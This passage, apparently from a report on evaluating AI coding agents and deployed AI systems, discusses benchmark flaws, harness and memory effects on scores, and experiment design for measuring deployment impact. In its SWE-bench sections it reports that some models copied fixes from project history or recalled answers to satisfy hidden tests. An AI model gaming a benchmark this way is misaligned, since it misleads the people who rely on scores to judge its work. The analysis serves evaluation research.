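All 500 tasks come from 12 Python projects, including Django, which is used to build websites, and SymPy, which does algebra. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that three of the projects supply 95 of the tasks. In METR's sample, the original human repairs changed about 17 lines of code on average. The benchmark therefore covers little of the work an agent would do for a bank with millions of lines of Java, or for a company that wants it to build whole features.

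The 500 tasks also make the score look more precise than it is for other software. At a score of 80%, the sampling error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, but that margin applies only to further tasks from the same 12 projects. For predicting how an agent would do on a different project, an approver has a sample of only 12 projects.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers judged that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had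 tests or descriptions so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely hard or impossible to pass.

In 49 of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, the tests for a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function named `get_annotation`. The task description doesn't mention that name, so an agent that fixes the problem without using it fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. One SymPy task describes a single fault in a function, but the original change fixed three, and the tests check all three.

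OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the 500. If no agent could legitimately pass them, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, which is 2.7 points above the 80.9% that the best model had already reached. A lead of one or two points near that ceiling is weak evidence of which agent is better at repairing software.

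OpenAI also audited only tasks that models had failed. This let it find tests that wrongly reject good patches, but tests that wrongly accept bad ones show up among the successes, which it did not check. Amaral describes the same one-sided scrutiny among computer scientists.

### Models that had seen the answers

The 12 projects are public, and AI companies use public code to train their models. To find out what models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task to draw out details, and a separate model judged how much the answers revealed. Because GPT-5 could see the original repair, OpenAI also checked that it had not given the answer to the models it was questioning.

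For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original repair or the problem's exact wording. Gemini did so from a task's ID number alone. OpenAI published examples from each model but did not count the affected tasks, so the audit shows that the models had seen some tasks but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI also reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen. That comparison may be confounded, because a simple, well-known bug is probably both easier to fix and more common in training data.

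The flawed tasks offer a stronger clue. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. One Django task required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and the inference that the hidden tests would probably check for new behaviour. A programmer who knows Django well might remember the same thing. This knowledge is useful to a company that builds on Django, but it would not help with private code that was not in any model's training data.

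Prior exposure to the tasks raises scores, while tests that reject correct repairs lower them. These errors don't reliably cancel out, because exposure helps most where the tests require something the description omits. As a hypothetical example, suppose 80 of the 500 tasks require a detail missing from the description. Agent A has seen none of the tasks and correctly repairs 85% of the other 420. Agent B correctly repairs only 80% of those 420 but remembers the missing detail in 40 of the 80 flawed tasks.

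Agent A: 0.85 × 420 = 357 tasks, or 71.4%

Agent B: 0.80 × 420 + 40 = 376 tasks, or 75.2%

Agent A is better at repairing unfamiliar code but scores almost four points lower. Even an approver who knew about both errors in the benchmark could not tell from the scores which agent to choose.

### The replacement had similar faults

After the February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

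OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company checked the new set for broken tasks. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, which gave 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers examined each task, and their judgements put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults it missed would raise the total.

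This time OpenAI also looked for tests that check too little and let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Apart from those tasks, the two reviews found that 23% to 25% of the benchmark has tests or instructions that mostly work against a correct repair. That agrees reasonably well with *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reports one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

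However, the best model scored 80.3%, and no model could score above about 75% if a quarter of the tasks were impossible to pass. Some auditors may have been too strict, or models may have guessed what the tests required. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models also copied fixes from the projects' recorded history, which had already led the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis to drop SWE-bench Pro from its rankings.

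OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in how people regard the scores. But other people can check its published examples, and its July audit reported faults that raise models' scores as well as some that lower them. OpenAI also had to retract advice it had given five months earlier.

### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

Passing the tests is a proxy for writing a patch that a project would want. To check how closely the two agree, METR paid four *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes enter a project's shared code, to review 296 patches by AI agents as they would in ordinary work. Two were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and one each from Sphinx and pytest. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most had passed the tests. The maintainers were not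 told which patches came from people.

METR also mixed in 47 of the original human repairs. The projects had once accepted all of them, but the maintainers now accepted only about 68%. Maintainers differ in taste, and a project's standards can change over the years, so METR treated 68% as the highest rate an agent could expect. For example, if the maintainers would accept an agent's patches for 34% of its tasks, METR gives that agent an adjusted score of 34 ÷ 68 = 50%.

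After this adjustment, the share of the agents' patches that maintainers would accept was on average 24 percentage points below the test score. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the patch broke other code or did not solve the reported problem.

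The human baseline of 68% is uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. A rough 95% interval runs from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. An agent with 34% of its patches accepted could therefore have an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which are now part of their projects. That would have raised the baseline and lowered the agents' adjusted scores.

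Some features of the study favoured the agents. METR told the maintainers not to require new tests, though projects normally expect them, and it removed leftover debugging files from the patches. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that usually run on a proposed change. They knew the patches had passed a set of tests but could not run any themselves.

METR mainly cautions that each agent had only one attempt. Human programmers use reviewers' comments to revise rejected patches, and an agent could do the same. Better instructions might also fix many complaints about style. The study therefore doesn't show that these models couldn't produce acceptable patches, and METR adds that newer models might do better. METR also found signs that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but it considers this evidence weak because the result depends on which models are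 included.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. With so few reviewers, some of this variation may come from individual maintainers rather than their projects. Either way, a company that expected a gap of 24 points in its own code could be far off.

METR also looked for good patches that the tests had wrongly rejected and found them on only one of 27 tasks. This result and OpenAI's audit, in which 59.4% of the tasks were flawed, can both be right. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing and asked whether a correct patch could fail the tests. METR asked whether the patches that failed were good enough to accept, and an agent can write a bad patch for a task with bad tests. METR's sample was also so small that the true rate could be almost 20%.

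METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model would complete half of the time. This figure was very sensitive to the grading method. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. SWE-bench Verified has few very short or very long tasks, so these estimates extrapolate beyond the data. METR trusts the direction of the difference much more than the individual numbers.

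### One model, one day, two scores

An agent's score also depends on its harness, and ARC-AGI-3 measures this effect unusually clearly. The benchmark consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then reach that goal. The scoring rewards players who need few moves compared with people. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the benchmark, keeps the tasks for its main leaderboard private, so prior exposure is less of a concern than with SWE-bench.

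In September 2026, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that the model's best score on the same games was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The table gives the scores and costs for each setting of how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost in thousands of dollars, Standard | Cost in thousands of dollars, Provider Adapter |
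|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the record grows too long, the adapter replaces the older part with a summary (*compaction*).

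Suppose a model works out on its tenth move that stepping on a blue tile opens a gate. Under the Standard harness, it has to work this out again on the eleventh move unless it put it in its notes. The Provider Adapter keeps the earlier reasoning. This probably also explains why the better scores cost less. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models process and customers pay for) with the Provider Adapter.

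OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% and produced about one-sixth as much text.

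### Which of the two scores to use

ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the like-for-like comparison, because every company's models use the same minimal interface. Customers can use the Provider Adapter result to see how well a model works with the memory features its maker designed. ARC Prize now reports both and labels them separately.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including one of TNW's own, compared scores from different harnesses: Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. But the article's title overstates the harness's role. Sol reached only 38.3% with similar memory features, though on the public games, so most of the gap between 7.8% and 99.9% probably does come from the model.

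There is a good case for using the higher figure when choosing a product. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT and its coding product Codex both retain reasoning and use compaction, and OpenAI trains its models to work that way. A company that buys Codex will always use the model with these features, so a score without them measures a setup the company won't run. Testing models under identical conditions can also put some at a disadvantage, because a harness that discards hidden reasoning hurts a model trained to rely on it more than one trained to write everything down.

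But a company may also build its own software around a model, and that software may not keep the reasoning. OpenAI warns developers to use its newer programming interface, not the older one, to keep it. If a company's software doesn't keep the reasoning, 99.9% could be much too optimistic. The company also can't compare Astra's 99.9% with a rival's Standard score, however it plans to use either model.

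Allowing any harness would bring back the problem of fitting a program to its test. The technology site Noqta reports that when ARC Prize tried a harness built around particular public games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings that every customer can switch on, but not harnesses made to solve the benchmark. Retained reasoning and compaction are general settings of this kind.

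The individual scores also call for some caution because ARC Prize runs each setting only once. With the Standard harness, Astra unexpectedly scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. Either the low setting suits that harness badly or single runs vary a great deal. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between the harnesses, though, because the Provider Adapter scored higher at all six settings, by between 36 and 80 points.

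### How memory limits change a coding score

The computing resources available to a coding agent can affect its benchmark score. Anthropic noticed this while using Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks by typing commands. Anthropic's scores did not match those on the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of faults in the machines' set-up.

The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system had treated this as a strict limit and stopped a task as soon as it went over, while the official leaderboard's system tolerated short peaks. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured the effect of these limits by running the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit.

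The agent's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1% when Anthropic tripled the limit, and to 0.5% when it removed the limit. Tripling the limit changed the success rate by no more than chance could explain, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing it raised the success rate by almost 4 more points, although errors fell by only 1.6 points.

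So the extra memory not only prevented crashes but also let the agent use methods that a smaller machine cannot support. In one statistical task, some models begin by installing many standard software packages, and a small machine runs out of memory before the agent writes any code. Other models program the mathematics directly and need little memory. A strict memory limit therefore favours agents that need little memory, while a generous limit favours those that use heavy tools. Which agent is better for a company depends on the machines it will provide.

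The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points. The company advises readers to distrust differences of less than 3 points between agents unless the testers document and match their set-ups. Anthropic's products appear on benchmark leaderboards, but this advice applies equally to its own narrow leads. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to choose the limits for version 4.0.

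Scores also vary when nothing in the set-up changes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models. Depending on which run they picked, the score of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points, even with the models set to choose their most probable output each time. If two equally good agents each have one run, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points:

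√(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.1

A 4-point lead would then be within the 95% range expected from chance. Averaging five runs of each agent narrows that range from about 4 points to about 2. But more runs do not remove the effect of a memory limit, just as repeated timings in one set-up did not remove the effect of link order.

### What a score can support when an agent is to change code

Scores are most useful for making a shortlist. If two agents ran with comparable harnesses and the same limits, and one leads by 15 points, it is probably the better agent for tasks of that kind. Such a ranking can hold even when some tasks are faulty. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the order of 19 agents, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order).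 Agents with similar scores may still swap places, and the ranking is less reliable if one of them has seen more of the answers.

A SWE-bench score is a poor estimate of the share of patches a company could accept. In early 2025, when leading models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. Those scores would have led most people to expect AI to speed up their work. The models are now old, so no one should base a decision on this result today.

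How much a benchmark score's error matters depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In a hypothetical example, a programmer needs 60 minutes to write a patch and 15 minutes to review one. If a person reviews every patch the agent writes, the agent saves time as long as more than one patch in four is acceptable. A benchmark score can support the decision to use the agent this way even if the score is wrong by 30 points.

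Now suppose that the company lets the agent merge any patch that passes the tests. Each good patch saves 60 minutes, but each bad one costs 300 minutes to find and undo. If *p* is the share of merged patches that are good, the company gains only when:

60*p* > 300(1 − *p*), so *p* > 83%

After the adjustment for noise, METR's maintainers would have accepted about half of the patches that passed. Not every patch they rejected would lose 300 minutes of work, since untidy code often does no immediate damage. But an approver would need much better evidence than a SWE-bench score to believe that more than 83% of passing patches avoid that loss.

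The tests available in real use are also weaker than those in the benchmark. The people who fixed the original bugs wrote SWE-bench's tests once they knew what each fix should do. When an agent works on a new bug, the company has only its existing tests, which all passed while the bug was there, and any tests the agent writes. An agent that solves 80% of the benchmark could therefore submit many patches that pass every available test without fixing the bug.

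SWE-bench also gives a patch that does nothing the same score of zero as one that deletes a customer database, so two agents with equal scores may differ greatly in the harm their failures cause. Before letting an agent merge its own work, an approver would want to read some of its failed patches to see how it fails.

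## How to test whether the AI system caused a deployment signal

After a company lets an agent merge code, or a hospital switches on an alert, it can count outcomes in its own work instead of relying on a benchmark. To credit a change in those counts to the AI system, it has to estimate what the counts would have been over the same period without the system. Random assignment gives the most trustworthy estimate. An organization that can't assign people at random can turn the system on and off, compare itself with a similar group elsewhere, or check what else changed at the time, but all of these methods need assumptions that random assignment does not.

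### Random assignment with a holdback

Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, report that users of Microsoft Office 365 who see error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. Heavy users see more errors because they use the software more, and they also cancel less often. A company that compares customers who use its new AI assistant with customers who don't can easily make the same mistake, crediting the assistant with a difference that comes from heavy use.

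In a randomised rollout with a holdback, the users who get the new system and those who don't include roughly equal proportions of heavy users and of people with any other trait, including traits nobody has measured. If both groups run at the same time, a difference between them that is too large to be due to chance must come from the new system or from a fault in the experiment.

The company has to compare everyone it assigned to each group, including people who never use the new system. Suppose 20% of customers who receive an assistant use it, and the average outcome for everyone who received it is 1 point better than in the holdback. If the assistant has no effect on the other 80%, the gain among its users averages 5 points. Comparing only those users with the holdback would repeat the Office 365 problem.

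Companies usually start a rollout small and then enlarge it. Combining the data from all the days can then reverse the result, as in this invented example, where the percentages are the shares of users who buy something.

| | Old system: users | Old system: buyers | New system: users | New system: buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 900,000 | 5.0% | 100,000 | 5.1% |
| Saturday | 500,000 | 2.0% | 500,000 | 2.1% |
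| Both days | 1,400,000 | 3.9% | 600,000 | 2.6% |

The new system did better on both days but looks a third worse overall, because most of its users came on Saturday, when fewer people buy. Kohavi and Longbotham therefore recommend keeping the percentage of users assigned to each system fixed throughout the experiment. A company that has already changed the percentages can compare the groups within each day.

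Randomisation does not show whether the company measured the right outcome, as Bing found when a bug raised its revenue.

### When two changes ship together

In the invented example at the start, a company installed an AI scheduler on the same day as a library upgrade. Cost per request was 100 with neither change, 91 with the upgrade alone and 90 with both. Nobody had tried the scheduler alone. A *two-by-two rollout* includes that case by randomly assigning machines to neither change, the upgrade alone, the scheduler alone, or both.

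Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, give the standard formulas, which the statistician Frank Yates set out in the 1930s. Let *n* be the average cost with neither change, *s* with the scheduler only, *u* with the upgrade only, and *b* with both:

Scheduler's average effect = ½[(*s* − *n*) + (*b* − *u*)]

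Upgrade's average effect = ½[(*u* − *n*) + (*b* − *s*)]

Interaction = ½[(*b* − *u*) − (*s* − *n*)]

The interaction is half the difference between the scheduler's effect with the upgrade and its effect without it. If the two changes don't influence each other, it is zero. Suppose the cost with the scheduler alone turns out to be 94:

Scheduler: ½[(94 − 100) + (90 − 91)] = −3.5

Upgrade: ½[(91 − 100) + (90 − 94)] = −6.5

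Interaction: ½[(90 − 91) − (94 − 100)] = +2.5

The scheduler alone saves 6 points and the upgrade alone saves 9, but together they save only 10. The company is keeping the upgrade, so the scheduler would save only 1 more point, less than the 3 points its licence costs. The scheduler's average saving of 3.5 points is higher than the licence cost only because it includes machines without the upgrade.

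If the four groups are equal in size, a two-by-two rollout estimates the average effects as precisely as an ordinary A/B test on all the machines. The estimate of the scheduler's effect with the upgrade in place uses only half the machines, so its standard error is √2 times as large. A company that has already decided to keep the upgrade should therefore install it everywhere and randomise only the scheduler. A two-by-two rollout is worthwhile when the company still has to decide about both the upgrade and the scheduler.

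Medical researchers often use a factorial design to get two answers from one trial. ISIS-2 randomly assigned 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks to aspirin, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, both or neither. The researchers assumed that neither drug would alter the other's effect, so every patient could count in both comparisons, and the results fitted this assumption. Assuming that changes don't affect each other is riskier for software. Walwyn and colleagues quote Ronald Fisher, who developed these experiments for farming, as saying that changes to any complicated machine or industrial process "must always be considered as potentially interacting".

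The number of groups doubles with each extra change, so three changes need eight groups and ten need 1,024. Researchers can test a chosen fraction of the combinations instead. One experiment on feedback to health workers tested six changes with 32 of the 64 possible combinations, which meant researchers could not tell some interactions apart. For an AI model, each combination may need its own training run. OpenAI might have had to train eight versions of GPT-4o to fully separate the effects of the thumbs-up signal, memory and the fresher data.

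Large websites often run many experiments on the same users at once. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026) describes how to estimate interactions from these overlaps without having planned a joint experiment. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend checking every pair of experiments. With 100 experiments there are 4,950 pairs, so testing each at the 5% significance level would produce about 250 false alarms even if no two experiments interacted.

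### A/A tests

An *A/A test* randomly divides users into two groups and gives both the same system, so any effect it finds is false. At the usual 95% confidence level, about one comparison in 20 should be statistically significant by chance. A much higher rate means the company is assigning users or calculating uncertainty incorrectly.

Suppose a company assigns people to versions of a chatbot but analyses individual requests. In the extreme case, each person makes ten requests with identical results, so the ten requests hold no more information than one. Treating them as independent makes the standard error √10, or about 3.2, times too small. About 54% of A/A tests, and of real experiments on changes that do nothing, would then show a significant effect.

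*Taxonomy Of Causes*, an online guide to faults in experiments, describes an assignment fault that A/A tests would reveal quickly. A company sorted its users into 1,000 equal buckets, but a bug gave one group one bucket too few, so a planned 50/50 split became 49.9/50. The bug was mostly harmless because it left out a random set of users.

An A/A test can't reveal a fault that only the new system causes. When Skype changed how its iPhone app delivered notifications, the new method let more telemetry through. An A/A test with both groups using the old method would have shown no difference.

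### Sample ratio mismatch

A simple check on the real experiment is to count the users in each group. A *sample ratio mismatch* is a gap between the planned and the actual split that is too large to be chance. Suppose a company plans an equal split and finds 821,588 users in one group and 815,482 in the other. The total is 1,637,070, so each group should have about 818,535, and each is 3,053 away from that. The chi-square statistic squares each gap, divides it by the expected number and adds the results:

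3,053² ÷ 818,535 + 3,053² ÷ 818,535 = 22.8

With two groups, chance alone produces a value this large about twice in a million experiments. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* explains that the company's experimentation system hides the results when this probability is below 0.0005 (a chi-square of about 12). Nobody should read this experiment's results until someone has found the cause of the mismatch.

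The formal test is necessary because a split of 50.2% to 49.8% looks harmless, and whether it indicates a problem depends on the number of users. The ratio of the groups is 1.0075, which would pass the rule of thumb in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* that a ratio outside 0.99 to 1.01 probably means a serious problem. With a hundredth as many users, the same percentages would give a chi-square of only 0.2. Vermeer, Anderson and Acebal note in *Automated Sample Ratio Mismatch (SRM) detection and analysis* that some experimentation platforms don't include the test.

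A gap this small matters because the missing users are rarely a random sample. Microsoft's news portal MSN once increased the number of cards in a rotating display from 12 to 16. Engagement appeared to fall, but there was also a mismatch. Some people had used the longer display so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them from the data. After the team fixed the filter, the data showed that engagement had risen.

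Missing users can also make a bad change look good. Lukas Vermeer's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the results of a real test with 9,463 people in the control group and 7,681 in the group shown a new page. The purchase or sign-up rate was 2.48% in the control group and 2.51% for the new page, a relative gain of about 1%. But the new page took about five seconds longer to load, and the system apparently failed to record people who gave up waiting. If the 1,782 missing people all left without buying or signing up, the rate for the new page was 2.04%, a relative loss of 18%.

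The same calculation gives limits for the larger experiment. Suppose 5% of the recorded users in each group bought something, and the second group lost 6,106 users from the data. The second group's true purchase rate was 4.96% if none of the missing users bought anything and 5.71% if all of them did. A recorded difference of zero is therefore consistent with anything from a relative loss of under 1% to a relative gain of 14%.

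Fabijan, Gupchup and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments*, classified the causes of mismatches using experience from more than 25 products at four companies. A mismatch can arise at four stages:

- **Assignment:** a bug puts too few users in one group.
- **Running the experiment:** one version crashes, loads slowly or sends more telemetry, so the system records a different share of its users.
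- **Processing the records:** a bot filter removes more people from one group.
- **Analysis:** the analyst keeps only users who met some condition, such as seeing a new button, which the other group could not meet.

Mismatches are common. Microsoft reports them in about 6% of its tests. At LinkedIn, they used to affect about 10% of tests that analysed only the users a change could have reached. Both companies had worked on the problem for years, so less experienced companies may have higher rates.

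To find the cause, analysts look for where the mismatch begins. If it affects only one browser, that browser probably has a fault. If other experiments developed a mismatch on the same day, a shared data system is the more likely cause. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) recommends checking when the mismatch began and looking at other experiments, and reports that most causes lie outside the experimentation platform. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends counting users again at each step, from their assignment to their first encounter with the change.

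Passing the check does not prove that the data are complete, because the groups can lose equal numbers of different kinds of people. The check also counts only people, so it can miss a change that keeps everyone in the data but records more of what some of them do.

### Rare harms, short trials and the ethics of a holdback

Detecting a rare harm takes a very large experiment, as the figures for psychosis and mania among ChatGPT users showed, and people are harmed while it runs. Suppose the old system seriously harms one user in 10,000 and the new one harms two in 10,000. An experiment would need about 235,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the end, the new system would have harmed about 24 more people than the old one. A company should therefore investigate individual cases as they occur, without waiting for a statistically significant difference.

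Keeping only a small share of users on the old system, called a holdback, makes rare harms harder to detect. With the same total number of users, a 1% holdback gives a confidence interval about five times as wide as an equal split. A company with a 1% holdback may be able to detect large changes in clicks but not a doubling of a rare harm.

An experiment can also be too short. Kohavi and Longbotham advise running for at least one full week, because people behave differently at weekends, and longer if the first effect may not last. For example, many people try a new AI assistant out of curiosity, and others need weeks to learn to use it well. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) notes that precision depends on the number of users and the length of the experiment. Testing half of all users for a week may be as precise as testing 1% for many weeks, but only the longer experiment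 can show what people do in the second month.

A new system is often no better than the old one, so the usual ethical objection to a holdback, that it denies some people a better system, often doesn't apply. Kohavi and Longbotham report that only a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's experimentation platform improved the metric they were meant to improve. Doctors use the term *equipoise* for genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better, and regard it as a condition for assigning patients at random. Kohavi and Longbotham argue that a company free to give a change to everyone without a test should also be free to give it to half of its users and measure the result.

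That argument is convincing for a new page layout. It is weaker for an AI system that may affect someone's health or job, because a company can be free to release a system without being right to do so. Equipoise, or uncertainty about which option is better, can also end. For example, it would be hard to justify removing emergency braking from randomly chosen cars now that several kinds of evidence show a large benefit. For a new system, a company can often avoid most of the harm of withholding it by randomising the order of the rollout. If the company can equip only ten hospitals a month anyway, drawing lots for the first places does not add to the overall delay, and the hospitals still waiting serve as the holdback.

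### Turning the system on and off

Randomly assigning individuals also assumes that one person's version does not affect anyone else's outcome. An AI dispatcher might find taxis faster for its own customers by taking cars that control customers would otherwise have got. The test would then show shorter waits with the new system even if the average wait in the city stayed the same. The opposite error occurs when the groups share computers. If the new version crashes a machine, the control users on that machine experience the crash too, so the two groups look equally bad.

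When users affect each other, a company can randomise whole cities or data centres, if it has enough of them. Otherwise it can use a *switchback experiment*, which turns the new system on and off for everyone in randomly chosen periods. Hu and Wager (2022) explain in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* that this design handles effects between users well but is vulnerable to *carryover*, where one period influences the next.

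Suppose a scheduler's full effect appears half an hour after it starts and lasts for half an hour after it stops. If the company switches the scheduler on and off in alternate hours, each "on" hour has 30 minutes with the effect and 30 without, and so does each "off" hour. The measured difference between "on" and "off" hours is then zero, however large the saving. Ignoring the first half hour of each period gives the right answer but discards half of the data.

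Halving the error of an experiment without carryover requires running it four times as long. Hu and Wager show that in a wide class of systems with carryover, the standard design must run eight times as long. Discarding the data from a suitable stretch at the start of each period reduces this to only slightly more than four times.

Switchbacks can also look more precise than they are. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that switchbacks often produce many observations but few independent assignments. If a company turns the system on for three randomly chosen days out of six, there are only 20 possible schedules. Even if the three best days are all "on" days, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20, however many requests the system handled.

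Switchback experiments suit schedulers and dispatchers, whose effects fade quickly, but work poorly for a chatbot if its effects on people's habits or moods last for weeks. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) also advises against them when switching is expensive or the system is changing rapidly.

### Difference-in-differences and placebo outcomes

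Sometimes a company or hospital introduces a system everywhere at once and nobody can turn it off again. The main option is then to find a similar group that never received it. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts the change in that comparison group from the change in the group with the new system:

effect = (after − before, with the system) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose that after one hospital introduces an AI alert, deaths fall from 20 to 12 per 1,000 patients. At a similar hospital without the alert, they fall from 10 to 6:

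(12 − 20) − (6 − 10) = −8 + 4 = −4

The simple before-and-after comparison gives an estimate of 8 deaths per 1,000 prevented by the alert, and this one gives 4. Permanent differences between the hospitals cancel out, and so do changes that affect both equally, such as a mild winter. The method relies on the *parallel-trends assumption* that both hospitals would have changed by the same amount without the alert.

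In the example, both death rates also fell by 40%. If the two hospitals' rates would have changed by the same *percentage* without the alert, the alert had no effect. Two reasonable versions of the assumption therefore give different answers, and we can't tell from these four numbers which is right.

An approver can check whether outcomes at the hospitals followed parallel trends for several years before the alert was introduced. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but something else, such as sepsis training, could still have changed at one hospital when the alert arrived. Hospitals may also buy an alert after an unusually bad year, and if that year was partly bad luck, the next one tends to be better even without an alert.

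A *placebo outcome* is one that the system could not affect but other suspected causes could. If the hospital with the sepsis alert also began to treat broken hips faster, extra staff may explain both improvements. PARTS ran a similar check on emergency braking by testing whether cars with the feature were also hit from behind less often. An analyst can also use a placebo date, by running the same comparison as if the system had been introduced earlier or later.

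If a placebo test finds an effect, something other than the system is influencing the comparison. A finding of no effect is reassuring only when the estimate is precise. For example, a placebo estimate of zero with a margin of error of 10 points either way gives little support to an apparent benefit of 5 points.

### A log of every change

All of these checks are easier with a log of what changed and when. The log should cover the AI model, the software around it, how the company records and counts events, and policies such as prices or staffing. It should give the date each change began to affect users, which may be later than the date an engineer approved it. Each event record should also include the version of the system that produced it.

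A dated log of changes can reveal another explanation, as the date Tesla introduced emergency braking did for the Autosteer figure. But an analyst cannot use the log to tell which of two changes made on the same day had the effect, or to rule out a change that nobody recorded. Splitting the results by version helps most when several versions run at the same time, because the analyst can then compare them within the same week. Unless the company assigned versions at random, though, people who update early may differ from those who update late.

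### An AI interviewer whose quality scores and failures both rose

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches. They rated nine features, including conversation structure, delays and whether sound and picture matched. The quality index is the average of these nine ratings. The reviewers also gave an overall impression and flagged critical failures, such as lost data or a dropped session.

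On 12 April, micro1 released a new voice model, rewritten speech software and a large revision of Zara's instructions. The table compares the two batches after that date with the two before. It does the same for a placebo date, 23 April, when the AI model's supplier launched a new version that Zara did not use. The figures allow for differences between reviewers, and "SD" stands for standard deviation.

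| Measure | Change after the 12 April release | Change after the 23 April launch |
|---|---|---|
| Quality index | +0.20 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Overall impression | −0.43 SD | −0.05 SD |
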